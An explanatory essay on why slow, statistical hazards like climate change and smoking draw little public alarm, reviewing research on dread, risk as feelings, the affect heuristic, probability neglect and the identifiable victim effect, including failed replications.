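# Why slow, statistical hazards fail to trigger public alarm

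## What a slow, statistical hazard is and what counts as alarm

A slow, statistical hazard is a danger that builds up gradually and whose harm appears as a change in rates or averages rather than as one event with known victims. Climate change is the standard example. Psychologists who study risk perception (how people judge dangers and feel about them) have long asked why such hazards seem to leave the public calm. In 2006, Elke Weber, then a psychologist at Columbia University, noted that some climate scientists were worried enough to go outside their usual venues and testify before Congress or write for the popular press. Citizens and officials, with a few exceptions, were much less concerned. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber attributed the difference largely to feeling. Worry moves people to protect themselves, and a delayed, abstract danger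 that they learn about mostly through numbers does not worry them much.

The paper's subtitle ended with the word "yet" in brackets. Whether people are scared now, and whether they were ever less scared than they should have been, depends a good deal on how fear is measured and what it is compared with.

### What makes a hazard slow and statistical

The label "slow, statistical hazard" covers three features that often, but not always, occur together. The onset can be gradual, with no particular day on which the danger arrived. The harm can be visible only as a higher rate of cases, because nobody can tell which cases the hazard caused. The victims can be unknown in advance, even when everyone knows roughly how many there will be.

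A cliff that loses half a metre a year is a gradual hazard, but anyone can see the damage, and the owners of the nearest houses know they are at risk. A medicine that slightly raises the risk of heart attack may do harm within days, but the harm is statistical because heart attacks happen anyway, and doctors can detect the extra ones only by comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Road crashes are sudden and leave a wreck with an obvious cause, yet nobody can say in January who will die on the roads that year.

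Smoking combines all of these features, and so does climate change, at least as a shift in averages. Van der Linden (2017) points out in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern* that climate change is difficult for people to experience directly or even to detect with their senses. People can feel a heatwave, but a warmer climate's part in it is a matter of how often heatwaves occur. It helps to distinguish the features because rival explanations of weak alarm rely on different ones. The owners of the eroding cliff, for example, should be calm if delay is what weakens alarm, but not if the cause is the lack of an identifiable victim.

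### Concern, salience and action

Survey researchers measure the public's response to a hazard in several ways, which can give very different results. Stated concern is what people report when a survey asks how concerned they are about a named danger. Salience is how high an issue ranks when people say which issues matter most. Action is what people do about a danger, usually at some personal sacrifice. Alarm is worry strong enough to raise an issue's salience or make people act, so someone who tells an interviewer they worry a great deal about climate change may not be alarmed.

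Judged by stated concern, Weber's puzzle is smaller than it appeared in 2006. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Jones, 2026) reports that 44 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change in Gallup's March 2026 poll, up from 25 percent in 2011 and close to the 2020 high of 46 percent. Among the 16 domestic issues in Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026), healthcare ranked highest at 61 percent, but the average was 43 percent. Climate change, which Gallup asked about separately, therefore worries about as many Americans as the average domestic issue does.

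Behind that overall figure, concern differs sharply by party. UPI (2026) reported that only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, compared with a majority of Democrats. A gap that large is a reason to consider political explanations of low concern as well as psychological ones.

One measure of salience is Gallup's open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In March 2026, fewer than one respondent in 200 named the environment, pollution or climate change (Gallup, 2026). The share was still no higher than 1 percent in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, although respondents could name more than one problem.

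Most problems have low salience most of the time, so the gap between the 44 percent and the 1 percent is weak evidence on its own that slow hazards are special. If the gap showed that the worry was hollow, worry about healthcare would be hollow too, since only 3 percent named healthcare in March. Social Security worried 43 percent a great deal but got no mentions that month. A pension shortfall is itself a slow problem, but terrorism is not, and fewer than half a percent named terrorism. Recent events account for some of the movement in the list. War in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February to 8 percent in April, as the Iran war escalated.

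Action is harder to measure. Weber thought worry might be necessary but not sufficient for people to protect themselves, though people also act without worry, as when drivers fasten a seat belt out of habit. Many surveys ask only about support for policies, which requires no further action from the respondent. Even then, concern does not always come with support. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,203 American adults in April 2020 about either climate change or the coronavirus. On average, people rated climate change as highly threatening. Yet of the 400 respondents in the climate survey who saw a list of research policies, 41 percent supported none of the three that dealt with climate. Two of the three, on reflecting sunlight and removing carbon, were contentious, so the figure probably overstates indifference.

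### Too little alarm compared with what

Calling public alarm too weak implies that there is a right amount. The usual standard is expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the deaths or losses it would bring and adding up the results. Fear departs from this standard in well-known ways. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the common example that people tend to fear plane crashes more than heart disease, which causes hundreds of thousands more deaths, but one at a time and in different places. However, expected harm leaves out things people may reasonably care about, such as whether those at risk chose the danger and whether they share in its benefits. It is also hard to calculate for a danger without precedent, because there is no record from which to compute the probabilities.

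Weber compared public worry with expert judgement. Climate scientists know far more than the public about the likely consequences, and Weber expected their training to make them rely more on statistics and models. But their feelings have causes besides the evidence. Weber thought some were worried partly because they had seen the effects first-hand in the Arctic or on Pacific islands. Weber also said that daily familiarity with nuclear power makes technical experts less worried about it than the public. Expertise concerns what will probably happen, so a person can accept an expert's forecast without accepting the expert's view of how much to give up to avoid it.

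Asking people how much safer they want things to be does not settle what counts as alarm either. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked American adults to judge 30 activities and technologies and say how many times safer or riskier each could be and still be acceptable. Handguns ranked highest for perceived risk, yet the average answer was that their risk was acceptable at about its current level. Motor vehicles scored lower, but the people who had rated the risks wanted vehicles to be nearly eight times safer. Across all 30 items, perceived risk was not reliably linked to how much people wanted the risk reduced, although the two had been linked in the 1978 study that Fox-Glassman and Weber were repeating.

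If two dangers with similar expected harm draw very different amounts of worry, or if one danger draws different amounts depending on how someone describes it, then something other than expected harm is affecting the response. Experimenters can test this without deciding what level of fear is correct.

### Dread and unknown risk

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, published in 1978, was an early attempt to find out what shapes people's judgments of risk. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine seven-point scales. Five scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and how far skill can avert it. The other four covered how soon the harm comes,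 whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it. Fox-Glassman and Weber put almost the same questions to 75 people online in August 2013.

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that seem new, for instance, also tend to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method for replacing such overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. With two factors, and with every rating on a standard scale, the model is roughly:

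rating of hazard *i* on characteristic *j* ≈ *aⱼUᵢ* + *bⱼDᵢ*

Here *Uᵢ* and *Dᵢ* are the hazard's positions on the two factors, and the loadings *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* measure how closely the characteristic follows each factor. Researchers name the factors afterwards, based on which characteristics load heavily on them.

The factor called unknown risk combines delayed harm, novelty, and poor understanding by scientists and by the people exposed. The factor called dread risk, or dread, combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, and gut-level fear. In 2013, unknown risk explained 47 percent of the variance in the ratings and dread explained 37 percent; a third factor would have added only 6 percent. The two factors were less distinct in 1978, when gut-level fear loaded about equally on both. Their labels come from Slovic's later work. Both samples were too small to compare the two results statistically.

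A few of the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected show how the characteristics come apart:

| Hazard | Harm immediate (1) or delayed (7) | Kills singly (1) or many at once (7) | Calm (1) or dread (7) | Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 |
| X-rays | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Surgery | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 45 |
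| Commercial aviation | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 |
| Nuclear power | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |

Smoking is the slow, statistical hazard on the list that everybody knows. People judged it riskier than flying but reported much less dread of it. The instructions asked them to consider the risk of dying, and on reflection they recognized that smoking is dangerous even though it kills slowly, but it did not provoke a gut reaction. Surgery also kills people one at a time, yet people dread it, so scattered deaths cannot fully explain why smoking arouses so little dread.

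Across the 30 items, perceived risk rose with dread and fell as hazards became more unknown. The fall is surprising if, as Nieman Reports suggests, people fear what they do not understand. It may partly reflect the choice of items, since handguns, smoking and police work are all familiar and deadly. The factors also describe group averages, so they may not describe how any one person thinks.

Weber used a larger map of the same kind, on which Slovic had placed 81 hazards. Nerve gas, reactor accidents and nuclear weapons fallout are at the high end of dread, and DNA technology and radiation are at the high end of unknown risk. Weber reasoned that people who pictured climate change as a gradual shift in temperature, rainfall or storm frequency would place it low on both dimensions, because such a change seems well understood and, in principle, controllable. For example, a person who finds Florida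 too hot or too dangerous can move to Vancouver. This sense of control might be partly an illusion, but it would still keep dread down. Only rapid, catastrophic change, or the thought of worldwide hardship for later generations, seemed likely to trigger the affective system, the fast emotional processing that Weber thought usually prevails over calculation.

Weber had no ratings to support this argument about where people would place climate change. Later surveys support about half of it. In 2020, Bostrom and colleagues found that Americans thought science understood climate change better than the coronavirus. But they did not think climate change was particularly controllable, and they rated it only slightly less dreadful than the pandemic, which was then a few months old. The survey recruited people browsing websites, and their quick answers to ten questions may not reflect much thought.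 Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public sees climate change as mild and manageable.

Understanding also seems to affect perceived risk differently here than the older studies would suggest. In *Predictors of the Perceived Risk of Climate Change and Preferred Resource Levels*, Mumpower, Liu and Vedlitz (2015) asked 1,321 American adults in 2013 about six threats linked to climate change, including flooding, drought and wildfire. People who thought scientists understood the threats better also judged them riskier. A plausible reason is that people who think scientists understand climate change also tend to believe what scientists say about it. Ratings of dread, likelihood, numbers affected and understanding together predicted perceived risk very closely (a correlation of 0.89), and political party and environmental values added nothing significant once those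 ratings were in the model. Part of that correlation is built in, because calling a threat dreadful, likely and widespread is close to calling it risky. Perceived risk in turn predicted how much people wanted the government to spend on the threats (a correlation of 0.77). By 2020, then, many Americans would call climate change dreadful when a survey gave them the word, but six years later almost none named it when Gallup asked an open question about the country's problems.

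## Risk as a feeling

A person can rate climate change as dreadful on a questionnaire without feeling any dread, because the rating records a judgement, which people can make calmly. Some psychologists argue that the feeling, rather than the judgement, moves people to act, and that the two often differ.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) gave this idea its name. The paper argued against the view, then standard among economists and most psychologists, that people facing a risk estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is and choose accordingly. These theories included anticipated emotions, such as the regret a gambler expects to feel after losing, but only as one more consequence to weigh. The paper focused on anticipatory emotions, the fear or worry a person feels now while thinking about what may happen.

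### What feelings respond to

According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, people both reason about a risk and react to it emotionally, and each process influences the other. But the emotional reaction also depends on things that barely affect the reasoning, so the two can diverge. When they do, the emotion often determines behaviour. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that the plane is safe and still not board it.

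People respond more strongly to risks they can picture vividly. In an insurance study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people would pay more for flight cover against death from "terrorist acts" than for cover against death from all possible causes. Weighing the consequences cannot justify this preference, because the broader policy pays out in every case the narrower one does. Flood insurance, by contrast, sells badly even with heavy subsidies. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy cover. In one study, this held even after the researchers accounted for how likely people thought another disaster was.

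Fear also grows as a danger gets closer in time. When one experimenter told people that a strong electric shock would come in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, those with the longest wait had the lowest average heart rate. Past conditioning also affects fear, and some fears are easier to learn than others. Monkeys raised in cages quickly learned to fear snakes after watching another monkey react to one with fear, but they did not learn to fear flowers after watching a tape in which the same monkey appeared to be frightened of a flower.

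Loewenstein and colleagues thought that evolution might similarly have left people unprepared to fear guns, hamburgers, cars and cigarettes. They found it "tempting" to explain the lack of public fear about global warming in the same way. This explanation is an analogy, and the evidence on timing also has to be extrapolated, since a wait of 12 minutes is not much like a wait of 50 years.

### The affect heuristic

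Paul Slovic and several colleagues developed a related idea, the affect heuristic. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and affect is the quick feeling that something is good or bad. When people judge how risky or useful something is, they may rely on this feeling instead of weighing the pros and cons.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because Slovic and Ellen Peters, in *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), used "the affect heuristic" to mean relying on risk as feelings in general. Loewenstein and colleagues were mainly interested in conflict between feeling and judgement, as in the phobic who stays at home. In the affect heuristic, feeling shapes the judgement itself, so the two need not conflict. A person who dislikes nuclear power concludes that it is dangerous and not much use. The difference matters for climate change. If weak feelings lower people's judgement of the risk, surveys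 should find that the public rates it as low. But the public could rate the risk as high and still do little if weak feelings only leave people unmoved, and the American ratings from 2020 fit this possibility better.

The main evidence for the affect heuristic is that the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because societies seldom tolerate activities that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, beef and pesticides. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. The researchers expected hurried students to analyse less and rely more on feeling.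 The correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students, calculated separately for each item, averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The difference was smaller, and only borderline significant, when they calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings (−0.45 against −0.33).

In a second experiment, over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short passage about each that dealt with only its risks or only its benefits, and rated all three again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage mentioned no benefits. But in individual trials, the passages moved the rating they were aimed at only half of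 the time. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time and the opposite way 23 percent of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 American and British adults. Three of the four kinds of passage had the predicted effect:

| Passage about the technology | Rating of the other quality | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
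|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The link between the two judgements is therefore fairly solid, but feeling may not be what causes it. Efendić and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that a change in affect caused the change in the second rating. People may instead understand "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. In a separate experiment with 143 people, summarised by Newswise, Efendić found that risk judgements depended more on how many cases of a danger participants could recall than on its emotional impact. Recalling cases also changed how participants felt, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

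### Weber's argument in steps

In the 2006 paper on global warming, Weber combined the risk-as-feelings hypothesis with research on how people learn about dangers. The argument, put as premises and a conclusion, is roughly this:

1. Worry moves people to protect themselves, and without it they take few precautions.
2. Worry comes mostly from affective cues, features such as a vivid image or a bad experience that set off fear without calculation.
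3. A delayed, abstract danger that people know through statistics has few of these cues.
4. Such a danger therefore draws less action than it should, unless someone supplies the cues.

Even people who worry about a risk tend to take one precaution and then stop, a pattern Weber called the single action bias. In one group of farmers, those who could store grain on the farm were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to have crop insurance (−0.47). Weber's explanation was that the first precaution relieves the worry that would motivate further ones. But a farmer with a full grain store may also just need insurance less.

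### Whether worry leads to action

Much of the evidence that worry drives action is correlational. Weber notes that women worry more than men about financial risks, and that they are also more likely to join voluntary pension plans and pay more into them. In a set of national surveys, greater worry about global warming was associated with greater willingness to pay more for petrol. But men and women differ in many ways besides how much they worry, as do people in different countries, and those other differences may explain some of the behaviour.

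Loewenstein and colleagues tried to measure the feeling more directly by asking 115 college students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, when the only alternative was a five-mile walk. On average, the students thought they would be more worried than a typical student at their university, and more likely to get out. Students who predicted a larger difference in worry also tended to predict a larger difference in the chance of getting out (a correlation of 0.58). However, the belief that a crash was likely could have caused both the worry and the decision to get out, without the worry affecting the decision.

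In a card game, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, went back to the risky decks sooner after a loss than other players did. They also lacked the change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, that other players had just before drawing a risky card. The patients understood the game and wanted to win, which suggests that they took more risks because they lacked fear. But the damage may have affected more than fear, and Loewenstein and colleagues accept that such studies do not prove a causal link.

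An experiment that changed people's fear without changing their information provides better evidence. Ned Welch, one of the four who proposed the hypothesis, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. About half of them first watched two minutes of *The Shining*. Of the 30 who had not seen the clip, 33 percent agreed, compared with 6 percent of the 32 who had. The clip contained no information about how a joke would be received, so fear is the natural explanation. But a week later, many of the volunteers had backed out, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

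Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the mad cow crisis in France. *Risk Perception of the "Mad Cow Disease" in France* (Setbon, Raude and colleagues, 2005) describes an unprecedented collapse of the beef market as consumers avoided beef after 1996, when scientists judged that bovine spongiform encephalopathy might pass from cattle to people. *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis* (Sinaceur, Heath and Cole, 2005) compared beef consumption with the words newspapers had used for the disease. People ate less beef in the months after many articles had used the label "Mad Cow", but articles that used scientific names had no such effect.

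Journalists may use the emotional label for different kinds of stories, which would make the field data hard to interpret. A laboratory study by the same researchers avoided this problem because the experimenters chose the label. People who read "Mad Cow" made choices based solely on their emotional reactions, while people who read a scientific name also considered how likely they thought harm was. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the way a hazard is described can change behaviour even when its consequences stay the same.

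In the French study, the government bureaucracy's actions on the disease followed articles that used its scientific names, not the emotional name that moved consumers. Officials can therefore respond to a danger without that emotional cue, and may act even when the public is calm.

The actions in these studies also differ from the action that climate change calls for. Someone who stops eating beef, gets out of the taxi or declines to tell a joke removes a danger to themselves, whereas driving less does almost nothing to reduce the driver's own risk from a warmer climate. Weber described worry as a push to escape danger or feel less at risk, and it is not obvious that this would make people support a carbon tax. The petrol surveys come closest to testing this, but they are correlational.

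### How feelings treat probability

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that the more emotion an outcome arouses, the less people weigh its probability. If worry came from calculation, it would instead rise and fall with the probability of harm. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1999 version of the work in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful electric shock.

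| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | about 1.4 |

A simple model of these prices is:

price ≈ *w*(*p*) × *v*

"Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks" reports an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. If people weighted probabilities at face value, they would pay 99 times as much to avoid the larger chance. The ratio was well below that when the outcome was losing money, and the two prices differed little when it was an electric shock. The usual explanation is that people react to a mental picture of the shock, which is much the same at either probability. The same insensitivity appeared with pleasant outcomes. Offered two prizes, people preferred the less emotional one when both were certain and the more emotional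 one when both were unlikely.

Later results are mixed. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large. But *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* makes clear that the shock in Rottenstreich and Hsee's study was imaginary. When people chose between lotteries with real shocks in *A shocking experiment* (2007), the estimated probability weights were similar to those from earlier studies of losing money. In older experiments, the heart rate of people waiting for a real shock depended on how strong they expected it to be but not on its stated probability, unless that probability was zero. If probability affects choices between real shocks but not arousal, feelings have less control over behaviour than the hypothesis suggests.

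Even where the effect holds, it is mainly evidence that people overreact to frightening outcomes, not that they neglect dull ones. At a 1 percent chance, even the people thinking about money would pay a dollar to avoid an average loss of 20 cents. A study of insect sprays is more relevant to slow hazards. People would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings. Most measures against air pollution or climate change reduce the risk of harm without eliminating it, so they may bring little emotional relief.

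The frightening examples also pose a problem for Weber's third premise. Cancer from arsenic takes years to develop and is detectable only as a higher rate of disease. The same is true of any harm from Alar, a pesticide that *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) lists among the cases in which strong emotion led people to disregard a low probability. The human form of mad cow disease is also slow to appear. Evidently, a delayed, statistical danger can still frighten people if it comes with a vivid name or picture. Weber's premise is more plausible as a claim about how people usually hear of climate change than about the hazard itself.

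### Belief, worry and the two systems

Worry can also follow from belief. According to *Emotion and Rationality*, a 2007 review, emotions generally arise from how people judge what a situation means for their well-being. On that account, someone who does not worry about climate change may not believe it threatens them. Differences in belief would help explain why many Democrats but few Republicans worry a great deal about it, even though the danger is equally delayed and abstract for both.

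Loewenstein and colleagues agree that judgements give rise to feelings, but they claim that other things do too. The horror film and the disease labels support this claim, because in those cases fear or its effects changed while the facts stayed the same. The experiments cannot show how much of the public's calm about a particular hazard comes from missing cues and how much from doubt.

Weber attributed the gap between feeling and judgement to two systems in the mind. One is old, fast and automatic. It learns by association, as when a person comes to dislike a food after being sick, and represents risk as a feeling. The other is slow and conscious and follows rules that people have to be taught, such as those of probability.

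Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul disputed this division in 2009, arguing that the features in each list do not reliably go together and that the evidence does not require two separate systems. Worry is hard to classify, because a person who lies awake going through everything that could go wrong is both anxious and thinking slowly and consciously. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended the distinction in 2013, replying that critics were attacking a loose version of it. In their view, the essential difference is whether a process needs working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind. Speed and the other features often accompany that difference but do not define it. They also preferred to speak of two types of processing, since "system" suggests a single mechanism in the brain.

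Weber's argument would hold even if the two-system theory were wrong. Weber already accepted that the systems interact and that reasoning works badly without emotion to guide it. The argument requires only that a person can judge a danger to be serious and still feel little worry about it. Phobias are the opposite, fear without a belief in danger. Smoking is a better parallel, because respondents in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey judged it to be riskier than flying but dreaded it much less.

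## Large numbers and unnamed victims

Smoking lacks one of the cues that stir emotion, a victim whom people can name in advance. In a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out the difference such a victim makes. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and a state where slightly more hospital patients will die unless it introduces a sales tax. He thought strangers would flood the post office with money for the girl, but few would shed a tear over the hospitals.

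The girl's life is an identified life. A statistical life is one that a measure will save on average, although nobody can tell whose. Suppose that 100,000 people each pay $50 for a safety measure that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they spend $5 million and prevent one expected death, so they value a statistical life at $5 million or more. The economics website Econlib illustrates Schelling's paradox with communities that often spend millions to rescue someone trapped in a mine but refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. Schelling did not think this irrational, because accepting a small risk to oneself is different from abandoning a known person in distress.

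### Three claims about victims and numbers

Psychologists have made three claims that are easy to confuse. The identifiable victim effect is that people give more help to one identified person than to unnamed or statistical victims. Insensitivity to number means that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. Psychic numbing, as Slovic described it in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), is more extreme, because total feeling shrinks as the number grows, and many victims can arouse less feeling than one.

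Slovic drew a curve for each way of valuing lives. A single formula can represent them all, if saving one life has a value of 1:

value of saving *N* lives = *Nᵇ*

| Lives saved | Rising (*b* = 1.5) | Equal (*b* = 1) | Flattening (*b* = 0.5) | Collapsing (*b* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

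The exponents are only illustrations. Slovic took the flattening curve from research on the senses, where an exponent of 0.5 means that a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. He gave no formula for the collapsing curve. Either of the first two curves could be a reasonable standard, the first if every life counts equally and the second if very large losses count for more because they threaten the survival of a whole community.

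On the flattening curve, value grows as the square root of the number of lives, so the first life saved adds 1 to the total and the 88th adds only about 0.05 (√88 − √87). Feeling per victim falls, but a bigger disaster still matters more. How people group the deaths also matters. Ten thousand deaths seen as one total have a value of 100, whereas the same deaths considered one at a time would have a value of 10,000. The public usually hears about a slow hazard as a yearly total.

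None of these curves produces the identifiable victim effect, in which people respond differently to a known victim than to an unknown one, even when *N* is the same.

### The Rokia experiments

The best-known evidence for the effect comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics, such as the more than 11 million Ethiopians in need of food aid. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

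Half of the participants first read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect. The lesson removed the gap, but only by reducing the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, close to the $1.26 given in response to the statistics. In another experiment, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after reading the statistics, and $1.43 after reading a letter containing both. Adding statistics to Rokia's story therefore seemed to reduce donations.

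Small and colleagues attributed the larger gifts to sympathy. Yet in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings and gifts were more closely linked for Rokia (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.39 for the statistics without the lesson), but this supports the explanation less strongly than a difference in feelings would have. The letters also differed in several ways at once. Rokia's letter had a photograph, concerned one child instead of millions, and promised that the money would go to that child. People may have given more to Rokia because two dollars could plausibly help her but would do little about hunger in Ethiopia.

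*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested whether people give more once a victim has been chosen, even if they don't know who the victim is. In a laboratory game, players who had kept their money could give some to a player who had lost theirs and whom they knew only by a number. They gave more when the number had already been drawn than when it was about to be drawn. In a field experiment, a request to help build a house for a needy family raised more when it stated that the family "has been selected" than that it "will be selected". Neither version identified the family. If this result holds generally, hazards whose victims are not yet determined are at a disadvantage in attracting concern, even when no victims are named or pictured.

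### What survived replication

Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and in certain conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little blame for it. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same experiments. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and after correcting for this they put the correlation at 0.002.

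Maier's team also repeated the Rokia experiments. FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. The effect explained an estimated 0 percent of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent. The donations were hypothetical, and people may be more easily swayed when they are holding actual cash, but an effect as large as the original should still have been visible.

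Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, proposed that identifying victims matters mostly when there is only one. Their participants considered either one sick child or a group of eight. When other researchers repeated one of these experiments with 1,835 Americans, people offered about $3 of an imaginary $5 whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and faces. Many offered the full $5, so the $5 limit could have hidden a small difference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018), which measured support for policies and volunteering as well as donations, also found that appeals about one person did no better than appeals about many.

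Some researchers still find the effect. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a good mood did not. Mood might explain some of the failed replications. But an effect that depends on mood and the choice of photograph cannot explain much about why whole countries stay calm about a hazard for decades.

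Identifying a victim seems to affect people's feelings more reliably than their giving. In the experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and descriptions of a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer aroused more emotion than an account of a hospital's work, yet it made people less willing to give, perhaps because money could no longer help that child. Even so, the result fits poorly with Weber's argument that affective cues would lead people to act, although Weber was writing about worry, not sympathy.

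Insensitivity to number has held up better. In the failed replication of Kogut and Ritov, eight dying children drew no more money or distress than one. Slovic describes an older study in which people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Most people apparently fell somewhere between counting only lives, which would have given the same answer both times, and considering only the proportion saved, which would have raised the second answer to 174,000. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* points out that knowing about people who cannot be helped should not make anyone less willing to help those who can be.

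People can take the number of victims into account when they have another number to compare it with. When Kogut and Ritov offered a choice between helping one child and helping the seven others in the group, 69 percent chose the seven. People who consider a hazard by itself do not have that comparison.

Some evidence also supports a collapse of feeling. Swedish students gave less to Rokia and a boy named Moussa together than other students gave to either child alone. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tended to help less as the group of victims grew. Selective publication could have inflated this result too. Large numbers do not always numb people, however. The victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 received more than $1 billion in private donations, which Slovic credits to vivid news coverage. If that is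 right, the size of the death toll did not stop people from giving once they could picture the disaster.

### Compassion and fear

Nearly all of these experiments measure compassion for others, but alarm about a hazard is often fear for oneself, which may respond to numbers differently. In a country of 50 million people, a disease that kills 500 a year gives the average resident a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of dying from it, and one that kills 50,000 gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance. Someone who fears the disease has a selfish reason to care about that difference, unlike someone donating to help its victims. Fear may still rise too little with the risk, because strong feelings can make people neglect probability, but that would be a different problem from numbness to other people's deaths.

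A named victim can also cause fear without sympathy. A smoker whose neighbour develops lung cancer may fear getting it too, even if the two disliked each other. Experiments on giving to hungry children do not test this kind of fear. Slovic quotes an earlier description of compassion as "a fragile flower, easily crushed by self-concern", which suggests that fear for oneself can even weaken sympathy. The findings on charity should therefore apply best to hazards that mostly threaten other people, as climate change does for many residents of rich countries.

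These effects may also apply to people who make decisions on behalf of others. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes a study in which doctors were more likely to recommend an extra low-cost test or an in-person visit when deciding about an individual patient than when setting policy for patients generally. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the government slaughtered millions of farm animals, most of them sheep, and changed its policy after a newspaper printed a photograph of Phoenix, a 12-day-old calf due to be killed. The photograph was probably not the only reason for the change, since the disease was already waning and campaigners had been demanding an end to the cull.

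### Judgements about human extinction

Human extinction is a hard case for all of these ideas because the victims would include everyone, even the person answering the survey. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild civilisation, while extinction would end it for good.

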